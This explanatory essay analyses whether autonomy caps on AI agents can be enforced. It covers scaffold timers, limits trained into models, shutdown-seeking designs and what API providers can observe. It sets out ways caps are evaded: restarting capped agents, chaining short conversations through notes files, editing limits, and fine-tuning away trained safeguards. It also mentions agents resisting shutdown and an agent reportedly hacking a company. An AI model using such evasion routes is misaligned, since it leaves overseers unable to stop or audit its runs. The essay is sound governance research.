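# Enforcing autonomy caps on open-weight and self-hosted AI agents

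## Autonomy caps and the case that they cannot be enforced

An autonomy cap limits how long an AI agent may work, or how many actions it may take, before a human must step in. Proponents see it as a safeguard against harm that builds up over thousands of unsupervised steps. Critics answer that nobody could enforce it, because anyone can download capable AI models and many people write or install their own software to keep an agent running. Who is right depends largely on where an agent runs and who controls each part of it.

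### Agents, scaffolds and runs

Definitions of an AI agent differ, but most depend on whether the system can use tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent as one or more models together with the software around them.

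That surrounding software is the scaffold, also called a harness. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold sends it a task, a list of available tools and a record of the work so far. The model's answer may name a tool and its inputs, such as a file to open or a test to run. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer, something breaks, or a person interrupts. When each call carries its whole context in this way, it is a stateless request, which means the server running the model needs no record of earlier calls.

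A run is one stretch of agent work from its start to the next human intervention, however many model calls it takes. If a programmer starts an agent at six in the evening and it works until they next check on it at eight in the morning, that is one fourteen-hour run.

The scaffold drives the loop, so it is also the natural place to pause the loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, calls the level of autonomy "a configurable parameter of the harness", which operators can adjust for each task and tool. Many deployed systems wait for approval before consequential actions. Others act and then show a person the result, or halt only on a warning sign such as an irreversible operation. An autonomy cap is cruder than any of these because a clock or counter triggers it regardless of what the agent is doing.

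Autonomy in this sense is separate from ability. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before each action. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which an agent's tools can widen or narrow. An agent that runs in the background all week but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. A cap on running time alone would treat it the same as an agent that runs for just as long with access to a bank account.

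### Four arrangements

Different parties can control different parts of an agent. An API provider keeps its model on its own servers and answers requests sent over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on suitable hardware. People without that hardware can pay an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. Self-hosting means running the scaffold, the model or both on machines one controls. Four combinations of these arrangements matter for a cap.

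| Arrangement | Who controls the scaffold | Who runs the model | Which outsider sees the model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's own agent product | The provider | The provider | The provider, as whole sessions |
| A user's scaffold calling a provider's API | The user | The provider | The provider, as separate requests |
| Open weights at an inference host | The user | The host | The host, as separate requests |
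| Open weights on the user's own machines | The user | The user | Nobody |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, belongs in the top row of the table. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions. At the bottom of the table, not even individual requests are visible. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, points out that when people run a model on their own computers and nobody supervises the network, outsiders have no common system through which to monitor it.

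Moving from one row to another can take very little work. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a scaffold that people run themselves, chooses a model provider for each request based on the user's settings and also supports local models, so an operator can keep every model call in-house. *WebAgents* (2026) packages an agent's behaviour as a signed program and shows, in three workflows, that the same package works with local models and with models behind an API. A user who runs into a cap at one provider may therefore be able to keep the agent and change only the model.

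### Osogami's proposal

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, the IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami (2025) proposed that governments regulate agents according to how autonomously they operate, to reduce the risk of human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Existing rules are mostly based on the computation used to train a model. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Osogami objects that agents gain much of their ability later, from the searching and planning they do while in use. Counting that later computation does not help much either, because the amount needed varies widely between models, several people can run the same search in parallel, and an agent can store the results of one session and use them in another.

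The remaining option is to count actions. Earlier researchers in safe AI judged an action by the state of the world in which the agent took it, but nobody can observe the full state of the open world or list every condition that might lead to catastrophe. Actions are easier to handle because designers decide which ones an agent can take, and the agent can record them. Designers can also leave out any action that is dangerous on its own. Osogami worries about combinations of actions. A handful of harmless actions is probably still harmless, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions is safe when an agent has optimised it towards a goal.

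The proposal calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if it carries very low risk. Under the simplest version of the rule, sequences of length T become acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length T−1 are strongly acceptable from any starting state of the world. The agent may then take up to T actions in a row without a human. If it behaves well at that length for long enough, regulators can classify length T as strongly acceptable and raise the limit again. An agent that has not finished by its limit can consult a human and continue under careful supervision.

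An appendix formalizes this reasoning. Let g(z) be an unknown measure of the danger of a sequence z, such that z is acceptable when g(z) ≤ 0. Assume there is a distance d between sequences, and that the danger of two sequences never differs by more than the distance between them. If experience shows that a sequence z₀ is safe with a margin ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε, then any sequence z within distance ε of it is also acceptable, because g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0. In Osogami's example, the known safe set is all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, the distance is the difference in length, and ε is 1, so the regulator may then permit sequences of 1,001 actions.

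The choice of distance is the weak point. If only length counts, two sequences of equal length are at distance zero, and the assumption then implies that they are equally dangerous, so a thousand web searches would carry the same risk as a thousand bank transfers. Osogami does not claim this, and notes that longer sequences are not always more dangerous, even though the space of dangerous sequences grows with length. The paper leaves the assumptions to empirical study. The rule is better read as a cautious way of raising a limit than as a guarantee of safety below it.

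Much also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside services or interactions with physical systems and people, and ignoring small steps such as producing a single word.

Actions are harder to count when several agents work together. With a cap of 100 actions, a user could split a job of 10,000 actions among 100 agents without any of them exceeding its limit. Osogami therefore extends the rule from sequences to action trees, which record how one agent's actions feed into another's, and then to more general action graphs. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N−1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the actions of the agents it coordinates, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up collaborating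 by chance.

In practice, a developer or deployer would file three documents with a regulator:

- a description of the action space, meaning everything the agent may do on its own;
- the autonomy limit, with an explanation of how the developer defines and measures it;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as performance records and test results.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Limits would differ by type of agent, so an agent that controls physical devices might get a different cap from one that mainly writes text. The agent would count its own actions and shut down at the limit. Osogami intends and expects this to slow the growth of autonomy.

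The paper also concedes that the scheme "cannot prevent malicious entities from exploiting technical loopholes" and relies instead on legal penalties for developers and deployers. This limitation extends beyond malicious entities. Ansari separates the developer of a model, the deployer who serves it, the user, and the person who retrains it or builds a scaffold around it. Someone who runs downloaded weights in a home-made scaffold may fill all of these roles except the original developer's. The filing would then have to come from the person the cap restrains, who may be impatient rather than malicious.

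Other proposals would restrict different things. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them, because nobody can safely test such agents. An agent that plans over long periods far better than humans, and pursues a reward that humans can withhold, has an incentive to remove human control, and testing is unlikely to reveal this. A bill in the US Congress, described by the news site Forkast, would permanently ban superintelligent AI. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) would set ceilings on agency, with independent operation as one of its three dimensions. Boddy and Joseph propose to measure and adjust agency through a model's internal activations, but they have not yet tested the method.

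Anthropic disagrees and says it is too early to mandate specific patterns of oversight. Experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, and the company concludes that a duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". A cap is much looser because it requires a human only occasionally, but it still fixes in advance when a human must be involved. Anthropic would rather focus on whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, adds that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. That burden gives people a motive to get round a cap.

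### What it means for a cap to bind

A cap binds people if it changes what they do when they would rather exceed it. Compliance alone is poor evidence of this, because a firm whose engineers already check their agents every hour will comply with a four-hour cap without changing anything it does. The people who matter are those who want to run agents for longer than the cap allows, and a cap needs four things to bind them.

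An autonomy cap needs a quantity that someone can measure. Hours are easy to measure, but the amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode of one model that produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. The number of actions tracks the work better, but people can dispute what counts as an action. A cap also needs to define when a run ends. In Feng and colleagues' terminology, an agent's user may itself be an AI, so a rule that required only "user approval" would let one program approve another's work indefinitely.

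Someone other than the operator must also be able to observe that quantity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines three ways to make agents more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A log's reliability depends on who can alter it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* reports that OpenClaw keeps its audit log in a folder that a compromised agent can overwrite. A user who owns the machine can usually edit such a file too.

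Enforcement also requires a way to identify the operator. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability for AI agents, argues that holding a person accountable first requires answering the question "Which AI Did It?" That is hard when agents can copy themselves, split and merge. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that open-source agents and hobby projects lack the identity systems that large organisations can build.

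Finally, enforcing a cap requires a sanction or a technical stop. A sanction, such as a fine or the loss of an account, follows a violation, while a technical stop, such as a server refusing further calls, prevents one. Interest in technical stops rose in July 2026, when two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent in testing had hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A technical stop reduces the need to know who the operator is but does not remove it, because a provider that cuts off one account achieves little if the same person can open another.

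Many of the parts needed to enforce a cap already exist. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and found that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. None of the twenty limits the length of a run, but some are similar, such as rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. Ansari judged thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, and none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. The ratings are based on what commercial providers offer, so they are weak evidence about models on private machines. They do suggest that enforcement is a matter of degree, and that a cap could work on casual users long before it worked on determined ones.

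### The argument against enforceability

The case that caps cannot bind has five steps:

1. Whoever runs the scaffold controls the timer.
2. API providers cannot reliably see or stop long runs.
3. Open-weight models are good enough to replace capped ones.
4. Neither inference hosts nor the law can reach the people who run open-weight models.
5. So caps mostly move long runs elsewhere.

If one step of the argument fails, the others can still hold. A cap fails to bind someone who calls a provider's API from a private scaffold if the provider cannot stop long runs. It also fails if the provider can stop them but an uncapped open-weight model is available and will do the job. A defender of caps therefore has to show both that providers can stop long runs and that either open-weight models are a poor substitute or somebody can enforce caps on the people who use them.

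Step 1 is close to true by definition in three of the four arrangements, the exception being a provider's own product. Refuting it would require a timer that the scaffold's owner cannot remove, for instance one on a provider's server or in the model itself. Scaffolds can enforce limits. In a controlled test, the runtime in *WebAgents* blocked all 716 violations that its developers injected and let through all 295 legitimate requests. That result does not refute step 1, because the user there holds the authority to execute and wants the protection. A better test would give a competent programmer the full source code and a reason to remove the limit. A timer in the weights might also be removed, since fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds the weights) can strip out controls that depend on the model's own behaviour, as Ansari notes.

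A provider would refute step 2 if it linked separate requests into runs, with few errors even when customers tried to disguise them, and then stopped the long runs without cutting off many short ones. Anthropic's statement that it cannot reliably link requests only partly supports the step, because it describes what one company could do in early 2026, when it was studying how people use agents and had no cap to enforce.

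Step 3 is about capability, and the useful measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A large and lasting gap between the best capped models and the best downloadable ones would refute the step, because anyone who switched would lose the ability to finish the long tasks that made a long run worth having. Current use provides some evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families. But their developers chose these models when no cap applied, so the finding shows a preference without showing how strong it is. Whether a downloadable model is good enough also depends on how tight the cap is. Few people would accept a weaker model to escape a two-day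 limit, but many more might do so to escape a ten-minute one.

Step 4 would fail if most inference hosts could apply a common cap without losing their customers to the rest, or if regulators could find and penalise people who run agents themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains why such enforcement is difficult. Export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but model weights are files that anyone can copy instantly, so they "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". The paper proposes controlling the hardware instead. Step 4 is strongest for a private person with a powerful computer. It is weaker for a company that runs agents on its own servers, because the company has a registered address, auditors and something to lose, and can be held legally liable whatever model it uses.

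The conclusion in step 5 is also a prediction, and measuring the leakage rate could test it. This rate is the share of long runs stopped by a cap that reappears on models or scaffolds without one. Suppose a cap stops 1,000 long runs a week. If 100 reappear elsewhere, leakage is 10 per cent and the cap has prevented most of the runs it targeted. If 900 reappear, the cap has mainly moved runs to systems where they are harder to monitor. A low measured rate would refute the conclusion even if all the earlier steps were true, since people who could evade a cap may not bother.

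Some users may respond to an autonomy cap by moving to systems it doesn't reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that closing off open-weight models, on its own, pushes the security problem into places that are harder to govern. *AI Identity* describes the same effect inside organisations. When company systems block employees' agents, the employees move them to unsanctioned channels that are not logged or audited. The people in these cases had ordinary work to finish and found their way of doing it blocked, as would many users who met an autonomy cap.

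The acceptable number of violations of a cap depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If damage grows roughly with the number of unattended runs, as it might with deleted files or mistaken payments, a cap that prevents nine in ten long runs prevents most of the damage. Osogami is concerned about a catastrophe that a single sufficiently long sequence of actions could cause, so even one long run in ten getting past the cap may be far too many.

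## Timers in the scaffold and in the model

The case against caps starts from the claim that whoever runs the scaffold controls the timer. The scaffold, which decides whether to call the model again, could enforce a limit on a run. The model could also enforce one, if the developer trained it to stop.

### How the loop sets the length of a run

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a large program from one database system to another. On each pass through the agent loop, the model requests a tool, such as a command to run the program's tests, and the scaffold carries out the request and calls the model again with the result. If each pass takes 90 seconds, with the model using at most a minute and the tools using the rest, a ten-hour job consists of 400 model calls of at most a minute each. The loop runs for the full ten hours, but between calls the model does no work for this programmer,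 and its server may be handling someone else's requests.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the company's API as "one request, one model turn, and your application decides what happens next". The API has gained many features since Anthropic opened it to developers in 2023, but this division of labour has not changed.

The model does have some influence on when a job ends, because the loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool. Some models do this too early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in at once, even when it had room left. The company's engineers corrected this from outside the model, by adding resets to the scaffold that cleared the model's context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't rush in this way, so the resets were no longer needed. A cruder scaffold could send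 "continue" every time the model reported that it had finished.

The scaffold and the model can come from different companies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly inside the Claude Code scaffold (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). So a time limit that one company writes into its scaffold does not apply when the model runs in another company's scaffold.

Long jobs do run into one limit set by the model itself. Each call resends the history, and a model can read only so much text at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives that model's limit as one million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each pass adds 5,000 tokens, the history of the database job reaches that limit after 200 passes, halfway through the job.

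Scaffolds can get round this by shortening long tool results and dropping the oldest messages, or by asking the model to summarise the history and continue from the summary. The agent can also keep notes in a file, recording what it has changed, which tests still fail and what it plans to try next. A new conversation then starts from the original task and the notes, and the model resumes the work without seeing the earlier exchange. The half-converted program is also still on the disk, so restarting takes a few minutes of rereading. The same methods let a job continue after a crash.

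### One run or twenty?

Now suppose the scaffold caps every conversation at 30 minutes. The database job becomes 20 conversations of 20 model calls each, joined by a notes file. At the end of each conversation, the agent updates the notes and the scaffold opens the next conversation, all while the programmer is asleep.

If a run is defined as lasting until a human next intervenes, this job is one ten-hour run. A log that lists conversations would show twenty runs, all within the limit. The cap has added some rereading to the job without involving a human.

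Osogami decided against counting computation partly because of stored results, and they cause the same problem for a cap on actions if the counter resets with each conversation. His action graphs would solve it in principle, because they can link the twenty conversations in one graph. But someone would still have to record the links, and a notes file is an ordinary text file that one program writes and another reads.

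Different ways of counting give very different results for the same work. The table compares the database job, done in three ways, with an agent that wakes every hour, takes two minutes and one model call to check a mailbox, and goes back to sleep. It assumes that the job divides evenly and that no human checks on either.

| Unsupervised work | Longest conversation | Time since a human stepped in | Total model calls |
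|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour job in one conversation | 10 hours | 10 hours | 400 |
| Same job in 20 conversations | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 400 |
| Same job shared by ten agents at once | 1 hour | 1 hour | 400 |
| Hourly mailbox check for 30 days | 2 minutes | 30 days | 720 |

A four-hour cap on each conversation would stop only the job in the first row of the table. A four-hour cap on the time since a human stepped in would also stop the chain of twenty conversations, but not the ten agents working in parallel. Someone would also have to attend to the mailbox checker six times a day. A cap of 300 model calls would stop all four jobs, including the mailbox checker, which is probably the least worrying.

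For scheduled wake-ups, a definition must specify whether the clock measures elapsed time or working time. The mailbox checker, for example, works for only 24 hours in the whole month. The definition must also specify when one wake-up continues another. A nightly backup that keeps no record of the previous night reasonably counts as a new run each time, while an agent that reads its own notes on waking and pursues the same aim is continuing a run. Using earlier work can't be the only test, because every agent in a software company builds on files that other agents changed, and all of the company's work would then count as one endless run. The definition needs some notion of a shared task, and the operator is best placed to say where one task ends and another begins.

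Agents that pass work to each other would need to share one counter, and its total depends on which actions it can detect. For example, an agent that can run code may write a short script that edits 2,000 files, and a scaffold that counts tool requests records this as one action.

Under a workable definition, a counter would probably cover all agents and conversations working on a task, and reset only when a person reviews the work. A firm could follow such a rule in good faith, and an auditor could check compliance against the firm's records. But the rule would give outsiders no way to detect twenty linked conversations on a private machine.

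### Timers for owners who want them

In *Hard stop for long-running cloud agents*, a post on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer describes an automation that got stuck waiting for a response and ran all weekend. The customer could already stop agents through Cursor's API, but only after noticing the problem. The customer asks for a setting that would end any agent after a chosen time, such as 4 or 48 hours.

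Scaffold timers work well for stopping stuck agents. A stuck agent can waste money, hold up other work or repeat the same mistake all night, so its owner wants it to stop and won't look for a way around the timer.

Scaffold developers have offered such limits for some time. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has settings for how many automatic replies an agent may give and how many rounds a group of agents may talk. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) also describes AutoGen's setting for human input, which can have an agent ask for input after every step, continue until it receives a command to terminate, or never wait for a human. Even under the strictest setting, which requires input after every step, an agent can continue after a delay without a human if the developer has supplied an automatic reply. A cap that counted this delay as human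 intervention would treat a lack of response as approval.

All of these are values in a file that the owner can easily edit, whether to raise the limit from 20 rounds to 20,000 or, in some cases, to remove it by leaving it unset. The owner can also keep the timer and have another program restart the agent whenever the timer stops it, and the scaffold's log will then contain no violations. Making the setting harder to find would slow down a novice but would not stop someone who can read the code or ask a coding agent to change it.

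Defaults still influence what people do. Cihon and colleagues found that developers who built on AutoGen mostly kept its defaults for human oversight. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default of running an agent's code in a protected container. If popular scaffolds shipped with a four-hour limit, many people would probably never change it, and it would stop a good number of forgotten agents. But the limit would not constrain those people, because they had no strong wish to exceed it.

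### Scoring autonomy from the code

If owners can change an agent's settings, a regulator might want to check them. Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its scaffold code, without running the agent. This is cheaper than observing the agent as it runs, and it avoids the risk that the agent causes damage during the test.

The scheme has five attributes, each with three levels. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it works in. Three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions are organised, how the scaffold involves humans, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing. An agent that can only talk scores low on actions, while one that can execute any code scores high. For organisation, a fixed sequence of steps scores low, a flexible but finite exchange in the middle, and an exchange with no set end high.

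Three researchers applied the scheme to ten applications built with AutoGen. They looked for settings in the source code, such as a maximum number of rounds or permission to execute code, and then agreed on a score. Eight applications reached the highest level for actions. Seven had agents that never consulted the user, and three set no limit on the agents' exchanges. Two of these three, Letta and Langflow, also never consulted the user, so none of the scored settings would have ended a run. The third, GPT-Academic, was configured to consult the user at every step, so each run would normally last one step.

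The researchers' separate judgements agreed fairly well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was highest on the attributes closest to an autonomy cap, at 0.67 for how the agents' interactions are organised and 0.65 for human involvement. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools and combine AutoGen with other frameworks. This is a problem for any cap that counts actions, since the raters had trouble agreeing on what an agent could do. The sample of ten applications is also small, and the researchers present the work as a pilot.

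Some features are hard to judge from code. The researchers ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. In two of the ten applications, one agent consults the user while the others work unattended. A search for the setting that involves humans would find it in both, even though no person oversees the agents doing most of the work.

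The method requires the scaffold's source code and settings. Anyone can inspect a public project, and Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI to grade all open-source applications built on AutoGen. Inspecting a proprietary scaffold requires the owner's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, and an inspector must first learn that a private scaffold exists. The score applies only to the copy inspected, and the owner may change a setting the next day. Code inspection could therefore support the kind of filing Osogami wants from developers, or help regulators persuade popular projects to ship with safer defaults, but it would not detect a person running an altered copy at home.

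### Limits trained into the model

A limit inside the model would at least stay with the model wherever it is run. Osogami suggests building the cap into an agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes within its allowed number of actions or shuts itself down. He leaves open how to make agents halt reliably at the limit, and points to earlier work on agents whose goal is to be shut down.

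In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such a system, its developers put a barrier between it and the shutdown button, and remove the barrier once it has completed its tasks. In one example, the button is inside a safe with a cryptographic lock. A system that cannot break the lock earns access by doing what people ask, while one that has learned to hack opens the safe and turns itself off instead of using its new skill against anyone.

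Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal is easier to specify than human flourishing, because developers can put a shutdown button in the training environment and reward the system for pressing it. Shutting down also ends the system's activity, whereas a system with an ordinary goal, such as making a thousand paperclips, may never be quite certain that it has succeeded and may keep using resources to check.

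The trigger in this scheme is a dangerous ability or a finished task. An autonomy cap would have to use a count or a clock instead, which changes the agent's incentives. A cap pauses the agent until a person has reviewed its work, and the agent may well continue afterward. Goldstein and Robinson warn that a system seeking only temporary shutdown may first protect itself against being permanently disabled, especially if it has another goal to return to. An agent that reaches its cap partway through a job still has that job to return to.

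Training may also fail to produce the intended goal. A system rewarded for pressing the button might come to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect it so that it can keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent that learns to value the steps leading to shutdown as rewards in themselves has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. A system that can shut itself down too easily is also useless, because it shuts down before doing its work, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out.

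*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what software can reach. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work if it fails at that. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the AI break out and find a shutdown button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it.

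Conitzer doubts whether people would stick to the plan. If a valuable system kept switching itself off, its operators might restart it with a stronger inner sandbox, and keep doing so until they had defeated the purpose of the safeguard. This is one concern among several for shutdown-seeking agents, but it is the central difficulty for an autonomy cap on a self-hosted agent, because the operator wants the job finished and the scaffold routinely restarts things.

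A trained limit can also be evaded without changing the weights. In a stateless request, the model's only information about the job is what the scaffold sends. A model trained to stop after 100 actions would do so only if all 100 were in its context. In the database example each conversation contains only 20, so the limit would never take effect. A developer could try training the model to recognise a long job from its notes, but the scaffold's owner controls the notes and can leave out dates and step counts. A model that reacted to subtler signs would also refuse new tasks that build on earlier work.

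Developers have had more success with models that stop to ask questions. Anthropic's study of how people use its agents found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. These pauses are valuable oversight because the model may notice that an instruction is ambiguous before its user does. But they depend on the model's uncertainty and have no fixed relation to time, so an agent that is confidently wrong may work for hours without asking anything. An owner who dislikes the interruptions can tell the model to use its own judgement, or have the scaffold supply an automatic reply.

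### Safeguards that survive retraining

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain them, so a limit built into an open-weight model lasts only if it is hard to train away. Researchers have been working on such safeguards for other purposes, mainly to stop models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated retraining attempts during training and adjusted the model so that its safeguards would survive them. They reported safeguards that held through hundreds of weight updates in further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) urged caution about such results in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showing how easily a test can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

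Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use the information if someone placed it in their context, for instance through a search tool.

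Moonshot AI tried something similar on a commercial model in October 2026. It had noticed that its models got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, but kept the general coding tasks.

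The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the agent's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81.0 per cent. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model was still very capable at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, managed only 33.3 per cent. Much of the improvement since then evidently came with general skill at programming.

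Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, before anyone retrains it. The weights are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models have less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than developers of hosted models.

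Persistence would be much harder to leave out of training data than hacking. A filter can look for text about exploits because its subject is recognisable. But the habits that keep an agent going for ten hours, such as checking a result, noticing an error, trying another approach and remembering the original aim, appear in almost any good example of programming or mathematics. A model without these habits would also be bad at ten-minute jobs.

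Long jobs are also a large part of what developers are selling. In the release that cut back hacking, Moonshot AI used large-scale reinforcement learning to make its model better at long coding jobs. Its showpiece was an internal test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and improved the controller over 167 missions and 420 independent reviews. The simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. The model also found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles, according to Maier. Maier treats the story as an anecdote and not a measurement, but it gives a fair idea of what the company wants customers to notice.

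A developer could try to weaken a model's long-range planning while preserving its skill on short tasks. The finding in *Deep Ignorance* about information supplied in context is a serious problem for this approach, because a scaffold can supply much of the planning that the model lacks. It can break the job into short tasks, store the plan in a file and give the model one item at a time. The better the model is at half-hour tasks, the more a scaffold can achieve by stringing them together.

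## What API providers can see of a long run

The owner of a scaffold could not alter a timer that runs on a provider's server. But a provider can time a run only if it can tell which requests are part of that run, and critics of caps argue that API providers cannot do this reliably. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents supports the critics' claim for the public API, but not for the company's own coding agent.

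### Whole sessions and single calls

For the study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) from the public API and analysed each one separately. It could analyse whole sessions from Claude Code, its own product.

Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the model starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. It did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to the rise.

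A provider that can see whole sessions can also see when people intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. A provider with this data has most of what it needs to apply an autonomy cap.

A four-hour cap would have affected fewer than one in a thousand of the turns in the study. That probably understates its effect on runs, because a turn ends when the model finishes, even if nobody looks at the work until the next morning. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out unattended jobs started by scripts, which seem most likely to exceed a cap.

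Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions instead of minutes. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at their task got about five actions per prompt, and experts about twelve. A cap of 100 actions per prompt would rarely have interrupted the people in this study. The follow-up again excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

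Companies other than the model provider can make similar measurements. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* timed turns using Claude Code's telemetry, the usage data the software reports as it runs. An auditor with access to a customer's telemetry might not need the provider's records.

Anthropic had much less information about runs on the public API. It asked Claude to judge each sampled tool call from the instructions and conversation around it. Claude judged that 73 per cent of calls had a human involved in some way and 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67 per cent of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87 per cent). But Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person reviewed an agent's work after it left the API.

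The sample is also drawn from calls rather than agents, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls is a hundred times as likely to appear in it as one that makes ten. None of the API figures measures the length of a run, because Anthropic could not reliably link requests to one another. The study covers one provider over a few months, and other providers may be able to see more or less of a run.

A single stateless request can still reveal a lot because it includes the conversation history. In the ten-hour database job, a request sent just before the history reached the model's limit would contain records of nearly 200 earlier passes. The provider could count the tool results in that request, without linking it to others, to find the minimum number of actions taken. It could not tell how long the agent had been running unless the history included dates. The count would drop each time the scaffold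 summarised the history or started a new conversation.

### Who holds the history

A provider that runs less of an agent holds less of its history. The table lists eight arrangements, roughly from most to least visible to the provider.

| Arrangement | Who holds the session history | Who could time a run |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own product | Provider, often with a copy on the user's machine | Provider or customer |
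| Hosted agent service | Provider, until the customer deletes it | Provider or customer |
| Hosted service with the customer's sandbox | Provider | Provider or customer |
| API that stores conversations | Provider, one conversation at a time | Customer; provider within a conversation |
| Stateless requests | Customer | Customer; provider only by linking requests |
| Access through a cloud reseller | Customer | Customer; often only the reseller could link requests |
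| Zero data retention | Customer | Customer; provider only by linking requests without keeping their text |
| Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | Customer, in its own database | Customer; others only by linking requests |

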